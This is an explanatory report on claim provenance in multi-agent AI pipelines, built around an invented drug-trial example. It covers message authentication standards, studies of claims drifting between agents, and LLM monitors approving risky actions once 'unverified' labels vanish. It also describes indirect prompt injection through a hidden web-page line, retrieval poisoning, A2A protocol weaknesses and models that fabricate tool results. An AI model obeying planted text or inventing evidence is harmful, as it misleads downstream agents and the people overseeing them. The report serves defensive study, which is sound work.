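# Claim provenance in multi-agent AI systems: checking that a message is grounded as well as authentic

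## Agents, messages, claims and evidence

Claim provenance is the record of which source a statement came from, who took it from that source, and who has repeated or reworded it since. It matters in multi-agent AI systems because agents usually pass their findings to one another as ordinary prose and tend to leave out the evidence. Established security methods let a receiving program check who sent a message, but not whether anything supports its content.

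### How one agent's output reaches the next

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that can also act. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), an agent in this loop observes its environment, plans, calls tools, updates its memory and verifies outcomes.

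LlamaIndex's tutorial page *2. Agent Loop* describes a simple loop. A program sends the model the user's request with a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request for a tool, such as one that fetches a web page. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the list back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

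The program, not the model, therefore opens web pages and pastes what it finds into the model's input. When the model later writes "I fetched the page", it generates that sentence the same way it generates every other sentence. The program may hold a record of the tool call, but nothing in the basic loop checks the model's sentence against that record.

A pipeline is a series of agents in which the output of one becomes part of the input of the next. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines these, and another agent matches the statements in the finished report to sources. Anthropic reported that such a system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, which suggests why developers build them.

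Each time one agent hands work to another, it condenses the material. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Code tool, a subagent works in a separate context and "returns only the summary". This keeps search results and logs out of the main conversation, but the receiving agent does not see the material behind the summary. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested the simplest form of pipeline, in which each agent is a fresh model call with no memory and sees only the text that the previous agent wrote. Longer chains are common. Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, considers a knowledge base that AI agents maintain and counts at least four contributors to a single answer: the original source, the software that extracts text from it, the model that writes an article from the extract, and the model that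 answers a question from the article. Any of them can omit, distort or invent something.

### An invented example

Suppose that two agents are preparing a health article. The drug, the trial and the doctor in what follows are all invented. A research agent sends a writing agent this message, with a valid digital signature:

> Drug D cut relapse by 30% (source S). I fetched S today. Dr Lee approved publication.

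Source S is a trial report in which relapse fell from 20% to 14% among patients who completed treatment, and from 20% to 18% among all patients. These are relative reductions of 30% and 10%. The 30% in the message therefore follows from S, but the message omits the restriction to patients who completed treatment. This omission is serious because patients often abandon a treatment because it is failing or harming them, and leaving them out makes the drug look better than it is.

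The message contains three claims. In the rest of this report, a claim is one statement in a message that a receiver can check on its own. "Drug D cut relapse by 30%" is a document claim, which is a claim about the world for which the sender cites a document. "I fetched S today" and "Dr Lee approved publication" are action claims, which concern what an agent did or had permission to do. The three claims need different evidence. The writing agent can check the relapse figure against the text of S, but it would need a record of the fetch to check whether the research agent opened S today. S is also very unlikely to contain Dr Lee's decision.

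Claims about actions can matter as much as findings. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own evidence, starts with an example in which one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. The first agent adds that a named person approved refunds up to $200, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a particular server. The second agent has no evidence for these claims beyond the message itself, and it will issue the refund if it believes them.

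### Authentic, unaltered, traceable, grounded, true

People use "verified" for at least five properties. A message is authentic if it came from the sender it names, and has integrity if its content is what that sender sent. A claim is traceable if the receiver can follow it back to a stated origin. It is grounded if the cited evidence exists, was available to the sender and supports the claim as worded. It is true if the world is as the claim describes. Authenticity and integrity apply to the whole message, but the other three properties apply to each claim separately, so one message can contain both a grounded claim and a baseless one.

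Three cryptographic tools serve to establish that a message is authentic and unaltered. A hash is a short code of fixed length that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data yields a different code, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to construct two documents that share one. A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a message and a secret private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. A certificate ties a public key to a name: it is a statement to that effect, signed by an authority that the receiver already trusts. (Mutual TLS uses certificates to identify both ends of a connection; a message signature travels with the message.)

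**Authentic but altered.** Suppose the research agent writes "Drug D cut relapse by 30% among patients who completed treatment" and sends it, unsigned, over a secure connection to a relay service. The relay trims long messages, so the writing agent receives only "Drug D cut relapse by 30%". The message came from the research agent but no longer matches what it wrote. A signature over the full text would have revealed the trimming, because verifying a signature checks both who signed the text and whether it has changed since.

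A message can arrive unaltered even when its claim can't be traced to a source. Suppose the research agent deletes "(source S)" from the example message before signing it. The message still arrives as sent, with a valid signature, but the writing agent cannot tell whether the 30% figure came from a document, the model's training data or another agent. Cao and Dou describe how the problem grows as agents repeatedly reword a message, until it is hard to tell whether a detail came from an early agent or a later one introduced it.

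As worded, the relapse claim is **traceable but ungrounded**. The writing agent can follow the citation to S and find the numbers 20 and 14. But the claim is not restricted to patients who completed treatment, and S reports a fall of 10% for patients in general.

The missing relation is entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must also accept the second. S's statement about completers entails "relapse fell by 30% among patients who completed treatment", but not "Drug D cut relapse by 30%". Entailment may hold in one direction but not the other, as when "relapse fell from 20% to 18%" entails "relapse fell" but the shorter sentence does not entail the figures. Cao and Dou therefore check entailment in both directions between an original claim and its later version. An agent has added something if only the later version entails the original, and has left something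 out if only the original entails the later version.

A complete log of the pipeline would not establish that S supports the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. It points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A log could accurately show that the research agent opened S and then wrote "30%", even though the unrestricted claim does not follow from S.

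**Grounded but false.** Suppose the research agent instead writes, "Among all patients in the trial, relapse fell from 20% to 18% (source S)." S supports every word, but if the trial's staff had mislabelled some patient files, the claim would be grounded and false. A claim can also match its source perfectly and be false because the source was poorly chosen. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its research agents consistently chose web pages built to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources that ranked lower.

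A model that never opened S might also guess "10%" and be right, but the receiver couldn't tell that guess from a wrong one.

Standards bodies distinguish between a valid signature and a true statement. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for signed digital credentials such as licences and degrees, states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". The party checking a credential must still evaluate the issuer and the claims by its own rules. C2PA (2025), the coalition behind signed provenance labels for photographs and other media, likewise says that its labels establish only that the provenance information is well formed and has not been tampered with.

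### How an honest sender comes to send an ungrounded claim

An honest sender here means one that nobody set up to deceive. Its message can still lack support in at least three ways.

The model may fabricate a claim, and Ghosh notes that language models are known to report tool results that did not occur. In the example, the request for S might have timed out, and the model then wrote "I fetched S today" because such a sentence usually comes next. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) provide some evidence on how often models invent support. They turned each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an evidence-based article supporting the claim. They then read 240 responses in which two open models had endorsed a false claim. In about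 12% of these, the models invented evidence outright, almost always where the query had asked for a piece of writing. In 43%, the models selected, omitted or misrepresented facts. The reasoning before the answer expressed doubt in 57% of the cases, but most of those responses still ended in a confident wrong conclusion. An agent downstream would normally receive the conclusion without the doubt. Both models date from 2025 and are fairly small, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current systems.

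The model may also misread a source or leave out too much when summarizing it, as with Drug D. This error seems to us harder to catch than an invented item, because the source exists, the agent may have fetched it, and the arithmetic is correct.

Finally, someone may have planted instructions in the text that the agent read. This is called prompt injection, and it works when a model follows the planted text as an instruction instead of treating it as source material. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) reviews earlier work on the indirect form, in which the attacker places the instruction in outside content that the application will later read. For example, the web page that hosts S might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling AI readers to report that Dr Lee has approved publication. If the research agent complies, its message still carries its own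 valid signature. An attacker may not need an instruction, since the paper also cites earlier work in which adding false documents to a database that a model searches was enough to produce the answers the attacker wanted.

### Why the receiving model treats the claim as a premise

The writing agent's task is to write an article, not to check the 30% figure, so it treats the figure as a premise. Models often fail to challenge false premises when they are working on another task. With reasoning switched on, the models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false claims, averaged across the five kinds of query. For the most forceful kind, which demanded evidence-based writing, the range was 37% to 70%. That kind is the closest to the writing agent's situation, although the false claims came from a user rather than another agent.

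A model that fails to object to a false claim may well have the knowledge to correct it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small language model, on the same facts in different framings. A falsehood persisted when a question presupposed it and asked about something else, such as the number of inhabitants of "London, capital of France", but not when the prompt asserted it openly and then asked for the truth. The study covers a single small model, but if the pattern is general, asking a model to check a claim as a separate task should work better than hoping it will object while writing.

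Citing a source can also make a model more likely to accept a false claim. Kumar and Chopra gave eight models trivia questions with a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the model's previously correct answers; the eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. Among the open models, the most authoritative wording had the largest effect and a hedged suggestion the smallest. Applying these results to the Drug D message is an inference, because the experiment did not involve messages between agents, but "(source S)" in a message from a known colleague is much like the notes that changed the models' answers.

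System design often does little to counter this. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that current systems often assume a baseline of trust between agents without modelling how strong that trust should be or where it ends. Some developers do set limits. Anthropic's January 2026 guidance for its Claude models says that a lead agent should treat its subagents' output as input, not instructions, and judge how reliable it is. This helps against a planted command, but "Drug D cut relapse by 30%" is not a command, and a writing agent that has seen only the summary has little basis for judging its reliability.

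According to Ghosh, a false claim accepted at one hop (the passage of a claim from one agent to the next) becomes a premise for every agent downstream. Once the writing agent accepts the claim about Drug D, an editing agent that writes the article's headline will work from the article's text, which omits the patients who dropped out of the trial.

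## What authenticating the sender proves

Sender authentication establishes which key holder sent a message and that its bytes did not change in transit. Agent systems use several mechanisms for this, which differ in what the signature covers, who signs, and what the receiver can conclude. In what follows, suppose that the research agent and the writing agent from the Drug D example belong to different organizations.

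### API keys and bearer tokens

An API key is a long secret string that a service issues to a customer. The customer's program includes the key in every request, and the service looks it up to identify the caller's account. A bearer token works similarly, but it usually expires soon and often carries a list of permissions. The service accepts the token from anyone who has it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, gives sample requests with the token in a header and the message to the other agent in the body.

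Nobody signs the message here. The issuer may have signed the token, but that signature covers only the token's contents, such as an account name and an expiry date, so the token would be equally valid on a request with a different message. If the Drug D message arrives with a valid token, the writing agent learns that the sender held the research agent's token, but the sender could be a thief who copied it from a log file.

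### Mutual TLS

TLS is the protocol behind secure web connections. Usually only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS the client does too. Each side presents its certificate and signs a hash of the opening exchange with its private key. Both sides then derive temporary secret keys, which they use to encrypt everything they send and let the recipient detect any change to it. Deutsche Telekom's white paper *A Secure Framework for Artificial Intelligence* describes mutual TLS as the foundation for two-way authentication between agents.

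The agents use their private keys to sign only the opening exchange. The writing agent can verify that whoever is at the other end of the connection holds the research agent's key, and that nobody changed the text in transit. It cannot prove this to anyone else later, because both ends hold the same temporary keys and the writing agent could have produced the encrypted record itself.

### Signed Agent Cards

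The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different organizations find each other and hand over tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a document that lists its name, skills, network address and login requirements. A client reads the card before it has any reason to trust the agent. According to *Card Signing*, a documentation page for the agent framework AG2, someone who tampers with a card could send the client's calls to another host, drop a login requirement, or advertise skills that the real agent lacks.

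A signature on the card guards against this, and version 1.0 of A2A defined the signing procedure. According to Ghumare, the publisher first puts the card into a canonical form, with a fixed order of entries and fixed spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The publisher signs those bytes and attaches the signature, a label for the key and an address where the client can fetch the public key. The client rebuilds the canonical form, fetches the key and checks the signature.

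The client then knows that the holder of that key published exactly this card. It still has to find out who the key holder is, because an impostor who replaces the whole card can also supply a key of its own. Ghumare similarly argues that after verifying the signature, the client must decide separately whether to trust the organization behind the key. The signature also covers only the card, so the writing agent could verify that the research agent advertises a skill in summarizing clinical trials and still have no signature on the Drug D message.

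Publishers do not have to sign their Agent Cards, and clients do not have to check the signatures. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (August 2026) found 65 organizations that published an Agent Card, but only ten had one that a client following the standard could even read.

### HTTP message signatures

The internet standard RFC 9421 defines HTTP message signatures, which let the sender sign chosen parts of a web request. The sender writes each part on a line with its name and value, adds a line of parameters such as the time, and signs the resulting text with its private key. To protect the body, the sender puts a hash of it in a header called Content-Digest and includes that header among the signed parts. The receiver should insist on this, because otherwise the signature doesn't protect the body.

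The receiver rebuilds the same text from the request, checks the signature with the sender's public key, and recomputes the hash of the body.

A signed request remains valid if someone copies and resends it. To stop such replays, a protocol can add a time window and a nonce, a random value that the sender uses only once. The receiver rejects any request that falls outside the window or repeats a nonce already seen within it. Ghosh describes one agent protocol, ANP, that combines RFC 9421 with a time window and nonces. According to ANP's documentation, authentication alone does not imply business authority.

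Suppose the research agent signs the Drug D message in this way at 10:00:00, and it arrives two seconds later.

| Signed item | Value in the example | What the writing agent checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | POST | The request used this method | Pass |
| Target address | The writing agent's inbox | The sender meant the request for this agent | Pass |
| Content-Digest | Hash of the message's three sentences | The body that arrived has the same hash | Pass |
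| Creation time | 10:00:00 | The time is within the window | Pass |
| Expiry time | 10:05:00 | The time has not passed | Pass |
| Nonce | A random value | No earlier request used it | Pass |
| Key identifier | The research agent's key | The key belongs to the research agent | Pass |

The signature over these items also verifies. The body still reads "Drug D cut relapse by 30%", without the restriction that S requires. Content-Digest is the only item in the table that depends on the body, and it would also pass if the sender had written "90%". The writing agent has not opened S during these checks.

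### Delegated credentials

The mechanisms so far identify a program or an account, but they needn't show which person the agent is working for. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to add this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". Their design uses three tokens:

- **User ID token.** The user logs in to an OpenID Provider, a service that vouches for people's identities. The provider signs a token with information about the user, as it does for ordinary logins.
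- **Agent-ID token.** The user registers the agent with the provider. This token identifies the agent and may describe its capabilities and limitations. The agent's owner controls the keys.
- **Delegation token.** The user signs this token, which authorizes the agent to act on the user's behalf. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and it should state when it expires or how to check whether the user has revoked it. It can also limit what the agent may do.

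A service that checks all three learns that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and what that person has allowed it to do. South and colleagues want software to enforce the core permissions as machine-readable rules, because phrases such as "sensitive data" are open to interpretation. A language model could draft the rules from a user's plain instructions for the user to review. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss errors in the translation, and that some restrictions hold only if an outside party enforces them. The provider could also track which services a person's agents use.

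In the example, Dr Lee could sign a delegation token that allows the research agent to publish this article. The writing agent could then check the token instead of relying on the sentence "Dr Lee approved publication", but the token would not be evidence for the relapse figure.

An agent's description of its own limits bears a little more directly on what its messages say. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with credentials that don't state its limitations. The agent can't process a specialist's video assessment, so it makes a diagnosis without it, and people overlook its standard caveat that it did not use all the available information. If the credentials had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked for a human review. A receiver can learn from such a credential that the agent was unable to use some of the evidence, but not whether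 it read the rest correctly.

### A signature binds bytes to a key

Verifying a signature does not involve source S or the trial, so the result is the same whether S reports 30%, reports 10% or does not exist.

Ghosh writes, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." The same is true of an agent that is mistaken or has followed an instruction planted in a web page, because in each case the error enters the text before the agent's software signs it. Longer keys, shorter-lived certificates and better-protected hardware make it harder for someone else to sign as the research agent, but they don't affect what the research agent itself writes. In Ghosh's benchmark, models of six deployed agent protocols each accepted at least 71% of the false claims.

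*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence of identity, evidence of authorization and evidence of execution, and does not treat one as a substitute for another. For the Drug D message, all three together would show that the research agent sent it, had permission to publish, and fetched S, but not whether S supports the relapse claim.

We think a verified identity gives the receiver some evidence about the content. If 95% of the research agent's past claims turned out to be right, a message known to come from it deserves more belief than an anonymous one. This is a good reason to keep records of each agent's reliability. But a track record gives the receiver the same confidence in every claim of a given kind, so the receiver cannot use it to pick out the one in twenty that is wrong.

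### What authentication does achieve

Without authentication, checking claims would be of little use, because an attacker could replace a claim or its evidence in transit. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent that submits treatment details to an insurer's agent. If the two do not authenticate each other, a malicious agent could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent insurance claims, or the insurer's agent could reject valid ones because it cannot verify their source. A message signature would also expose changes that look harmless, such as the relay service's trimming in the earlier example.

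Signatures also make senders accountable. The writing agent can keep the signed Drug D message and show it to a third party, who can check that the research agent's key signed those exact words. Bearer tokens and mutual TLS leave no such proof. Cloud Security Alliance's *From Security to Proof of AI Trust* recommends that agents sign a statement of what they are about to do, for use in investigating incidents. It says the signature "will not guarantee wisdom, but it will guarantee attribution," though this assumes that nobody stole the key.

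Attribution matters because someone may have to answer for a false statement. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its website chatbot had given. The judge held that the chatbot was part of the airline's digital infrastructure and that the airline was responsible for the information. A signed message would make it easier to establish which company's agent made a statement. The company could then correct the agent and recheck its other messages, although this may come too late for anyone who has already acted on the statement.

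### Weaknesses in A2A

A protocol's authentication can also be inadequate. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in A2A that remain even when every party follows the specification and turns on its optional protections, such as card signing. They used language models to convert the text of version 1.0.0 into 929 structured statements. From these they built a map of the 37 states an interaction can be in and the 76 moves between them, then searched it for sequences of permitted moves that defeat one of the specification's security goals.

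The search produced 17 candidates. An automatic check removed one, and the researchers' review removed a duplicate and four that existing rules already prevent, which left eleven weaknesses. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it for attacks. It proposed nine, and the same automatic check rejected them all. The researchers found the eleven weaknesses by analyzing the specification rather than attacking deployed systems, and it is not known how many others the search missed. They checked three of the eleven with formal models.

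Those three all bear on whether a receiver should believe what it reads.

A2A lets an agent keep a conversation history across tasks, but the specification does not tie this history to the client that started it. Another authenticated client could add to the history or see answers that draw on it. In our example, an outsider with valid credentials might insert "Dr Lee approved publication" into the history that the writing agent uses.

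Each agent learns only the identity of its immediate caller. When the writing agent passes its article to an editing agent, the editing agent can authenticate the writing agent, but A2A gives it no proof that the relapse figure came from the research agent. This weakens accountability in pipelines where several agents could have introduced an error. Lotfi and colleagues are more concerned about stolen credentials, since an agent in the middle of a chain could collect the credentials that pass through it.

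The publisher of an Agent Card writes its list of skills, and the protocol does not verify them. An agent could advertise a skill it lacks, receive confidential data for the task and return invented results without breaking any of the protocol's rules or triggering an error.

The third weakness comes partly from a deliberate choice. A2A does not require agents to show each other their reasoning, memory or tools. This protects trade secrets and makes it easier for companies to work together, but a client cannot see how the other agent arrived at its answer.

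Lotfi and colleagues propose giving each conversation history an owner, passing a signed record of the delegation chain from agent to agent, and letting third parties attest to an agent's skills. These repairs look sensible, but, as they note, an attested skill does not cover what the agent does at run time. An agent with a genuine skill in summarizing trials could still omit the patients who dropped out. Lotfi and colleagues reported the first two weaknesses to the maintainers of A2A, whose steering committee has responded and is working with them on the specification.

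### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Work on agent identity deals mostly with who an agent is and what it may do. In September 2026, the foundation that hosts A2A published Ghumare's guide, which lists several things version 1.0 does not provide, including a standard agent registry and a defined meaning for the skills on an agent's card. The list doesn't mention checks on the content of messages. According to Ghosh, neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, gives a receiver an independent way to check a statement about what the sender did.

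The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage, having published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. iProov (2026), a company that sells biometric identity checks, lists NIST's six focus areas as identification, authentication, access delegation, authorization, logging and the link to a human in the loop. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that NIST received around 650 responses, and that more of the community wanted to adapt existing standards than to start afresh. NIST is looking first for baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people, and establishing that someone delegated authority to them. Of the six areas, logging comes closest to the problem of ungrounded claims, since a log could show that the research agent fetched S, but none of the six covers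 whether a report agrees with its source.

The British guidance has a similar emphasis. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* summarizes interim guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued in August 2026. The guidance asks organizations to give each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and only the permissions its task needs, and to keep tamper-proof logs. Joint guidance from May, which the centre issued with agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, also calls for a central point that decides whether to allow each agent action. These controls could stop the research agent from opening a patient database, but they would not block a permitted message for containing a wrong percentage.

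Industry bodies are working on the same questions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cites guidance on agentic applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. That guidance includes "Identity and Privilege Abuse". South also led a report for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes the OpenID Connect standard. The report, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), covers authentication, authorization and security for agents.

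Some proposals also call for evidence of what agents did. An Internet-Draft by Sharif separates identity, authorization, attestation, evidence and trust into five layers. (An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body, and most never become standards.) According to Sharif, current internet protocols cannot establish which agent performed an autonomous action, whether the agent had authorization, or whether others can independently verify the evidence. Such a standard could help the writing agent check "I fetched S today". It would not help check the relapse figure, because that is a document claim.

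## What happens to an unsupported claim as agents repeat it

Suppose that nobody checks the relapse figure and the writing agent passes it on. Every later agent reads the claim, writes its own version and sends that version onward. Each agent can sign what it sends, so all the signatures may be valid while one of four things goes wrong:

- The wording drifts. "Drug D cut relapse by 30%" becomes "Drug D prevents about a third of relapses" and then "Drug D prevents relapse". Each version is close to the one before it, but the last is far from the original.
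- An agent adds details. The claim now mentions "a large international trial", because articles about drugs often contain that phrase.
- A qualifier or label disappears. "Dr Lee approved publication (unverified)" becomes "Dr Lee approved publication".
- An agent takes repetition for confirmation. An editing agent finds the 30% figure in the article, in the research agent's message and in a shared memory. It counts three sources, although the article and the memory both copied the message.

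The evidence on drift, added detail and lost labels is better than the evidence on repetition.

### Drift and added detail in a chain of five agents

Cao and Dou measured how much claims change from their original wording. Their claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and were all labeled "not enough info", which means the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. The claims were unsupported from the start, and no agent received new evidence.

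Each claim passed through five agents in a row, and each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next. Some runs used the same model for all five agents. Others used five small, publicly downloadable models, always in the same order: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. Cao and Dou ran every claim three times with different random seeds. They do not state how many claims they used, but their percentages fit a set of 500.

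A separate small model then ran the two-way entailment check on each output and the original claim. An output counts as equivalent if each text entails the other, as expanded if it only adds something, and as contracted if it only leaves something out. Cao and Dou put contradictions in their own category and count the remaining outputs, which neither preserve nor contradict the claim, as drifted or lost.

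They also measured unsupported detail. A program splits an output into factual units at sentence boundaries, semicolons, line breaks and joined clauses. The score is

unsupported detail = unsupported units ÷ all units in the output,

where a unit is unsupported if neither the original claim nor the available evidence entails it. Take the output "Drug D cut relapse by 30% and was well tolerated; the trial enrolled 400 patients." It has three units, and the original claim supports only the relapse figure, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67.

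The table gives the results after the fifth agent. The columns headed "with record" come from a second set of runs, in which a provenance record accompanied the claim.

| After five agents | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
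| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Drifted or lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Unsupported detail | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

With text only and one model throughout, most of the change happened at the first rewriting. After one agent, 74.73% of outputs were still equivalent, and the next four agents together lowered that by another 12 percentage points. In the mixed chain, 79.27% were still equivalent after three agents, but only 41.60% after the fourth, Mistral. Because the order of the models never varied, the experiment cannot show whether Mistral rewrites more freely than the others or whether the claims had already become easier to distort, nor does it establish that mixing models is worse than using one.

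The unsupported-detail score rises when an agent rejects a claim as well as when it embellishes one, because a unit that contradicts the original claim is also unsupported by it. The instruction to produce a "verified" summary may also have inflated the changes. A model that cannot verify a claim might invent corroboration or write that the claim is doubtful. Either would count as a change, although the second response is better.

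### What the provenance record changed

A provenance record is structured data sent with a claim. In this experiment, it contained the claim's source, its evidence, the agents it had passed through and its support status, which indicates whether anyone has found the claim supported. Each agent received the record and returned the claim and the other items as separate JSON fields.

The improvement was large, but its cause is uncertain. The agents with a record had a different task from the others because they filled in a form with a field for the claim. Copying a sentence into a field is easier than summarizing it, so the form alone might have kept the wording stable, even without the source and support status. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately and list doing so as future work.

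In the mixed chain, Mistral preserved all of the record's fields in only 64.60% of cases, while Granite, which came next, preserved them in 99.93%. The test compares each agent's output with the record that agent received, not with the original, so Granite's figure does not mean that it restored what Mistral failed to preserve.

No one verified the claims in these experiments either. The record helped an unsupported claim arrive unchanged, with its label. If the research agent had attached such a record to the relapse figure, "30%, source S, not yet checked" might have reached the fifth agent word for word, but the figure would still have left out the patients who dropped out.

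### Fewer errors and lower accuracy at once

A chain of agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They used larger models (GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B), and each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers instead of only the latest text. The researchers scored each answer for hallucination from 0 to 1 by splitting it into claims, comparing these with reference facts, and combining the result with a language model's judgement.

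In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy fell too, from 0.789 to 0.769.

An agent can avoid errors by writing less or more vaguely, but it can lose correct facts in the process. If it replaces "relapse fell from 20% to 18%" with "relapse changed somewhat", the new sentence is hard to fault but omits a correct fact. Jamshidi and colleagues matched the claims in consecutive answers to see what happened to them. The later agent corrected 35.2% of the claims and made another 19.4% less wrong. It left errors in place in 21.3% of cases and made them worse in 7.3%. It also deleted 11.4% of the claims, and it spoiled or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been correct.

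Switching models along the chain may also explain part of the fall in scores. Llama's average hallucination score in the main experiment matches the last agent's score in the three-agent chains to six decimal places, which suggests that the last agent was always Llama and that Llama was used nowhere else. GPT-5.3's average likewise matches that of the first agents.

A further test of all six orders of the three models helps separate these effects. GPT-5.3's hallucination score was 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last, compared with 0.418 when it came first, so seeing earlier answers seems to have reduced its errors. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 0.789 or 0.791 in last place and about 0.792 in first. Most of the lost accuracy in the main experiment therefore seems to come from ending the chain with Llama, not from the number of agents.

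These results are compatible with those of Cao and Dou, who compared each output with the original claim instead of with the facts. Rejecting a false claim counts as a contradiction by their measure but as a correction in *Hallucination Cascade*. The topics also differ. A large model knows a good deal about photosynthesis and can use this to correct an earlier answer, but it would know nothing about a new trial of Drug D. Documents helped more than extra agents did. In *Hallucination Cascade*, a single model that could consult retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, at 0.798 or 0.815 depending on the table.

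### How the word "unverified" disappears

Losing a label can matter more than any change to the claim itself. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied this for one kind of action claim, that somebody has authorized an action. The claim went to a monitor, a model that approves or refuses another agent's proposed actions.

Hu wrote 40 requests that would be legitimate only with authorization, such as giving a contractor access to a company's analytics dashboard, and 16 harmless ones. Each monitor saw every request in four versions. One had no statement about authorization. The other three added "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized", the bare statement "this action is authorized", or the same statement preceded by "VERIFIED".

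Removing the "unverified" wording raised the approval rate for risky requests from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor, from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B, and from 6% to 98.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. (For the models that Hu ran locally, these are average probabilities of approval.) The nine local monitors approved the unlabeled statement about as often as the one marked "VERIFIED"; the rates differed by less than six percentage points. The monitors seem to have treated the unlabeled statement as if someone had checked it.

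Six of the eleven monitors approved 65% to 100% of the risky requests even when they were marked "unverified". Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of requests when they did not mention authorization and 99% when they included an authorization claim marked as unverified, so preserving the label would achieve almost nothing with a monitor like this.

In the same test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the risky requests under the word "unverified" and 87% when Hu replaced it with "requester-reported". A record that says where a claim came from, but not whether it is supported, may therefore leave a reader too trusting.

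Hu next gave labelled claims to models doing ordinary pipeline jobs. Five summarizers dropped the label's meaning in 10% to 13% of 60 summaries, and most of these losses came from the smallest model. Memory compressors, which shorten notes for storage, lost the meaning in 36% to 90% of notes, depending on the model. One output read, "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization." Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged whether the meaning had survived. They agreed on most items, but there were no human judgments to check them against.

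Hu then ran the steps together, with no attacker, using a small summarizer, a memory compressor and a monitor. The rate of risky approvals had been between 0% and 5% with the label intact. After the two rewriting steps, it was 81% for Llama-3.1-8B, 67% for Qwen2.5-7B and 57% for Qwen2.5-14B.

The same monitors also refused 47% to 100% of the harmless requests while the label was present, and none after it was gone. The label seems to have made them cautious about everything without helping them tell which requests were harmless. A developer who looked only at refusals of harmless requests might conclude that the lossy pipeline worked better.

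A better summarizer kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but two of the monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summaries often stated the authorization as the main point and put the caveat at the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." A reader could easily miss that the caveat applied to the authorization.

One possible fix is to instruct the monitor to refuse any authorization that nobody has verified. Hu tried this with six models. It worked for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, where removing the label no longer raised approval. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the label had a larger effect than before, and Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many harmless requests that carried a verified authorization. Because the outcome depends on whether the model can apply the rule, a developer would have to test it again after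 every change of model. The rule also relies on the word "VERIFIED" in the text, which any upstream agent could write.

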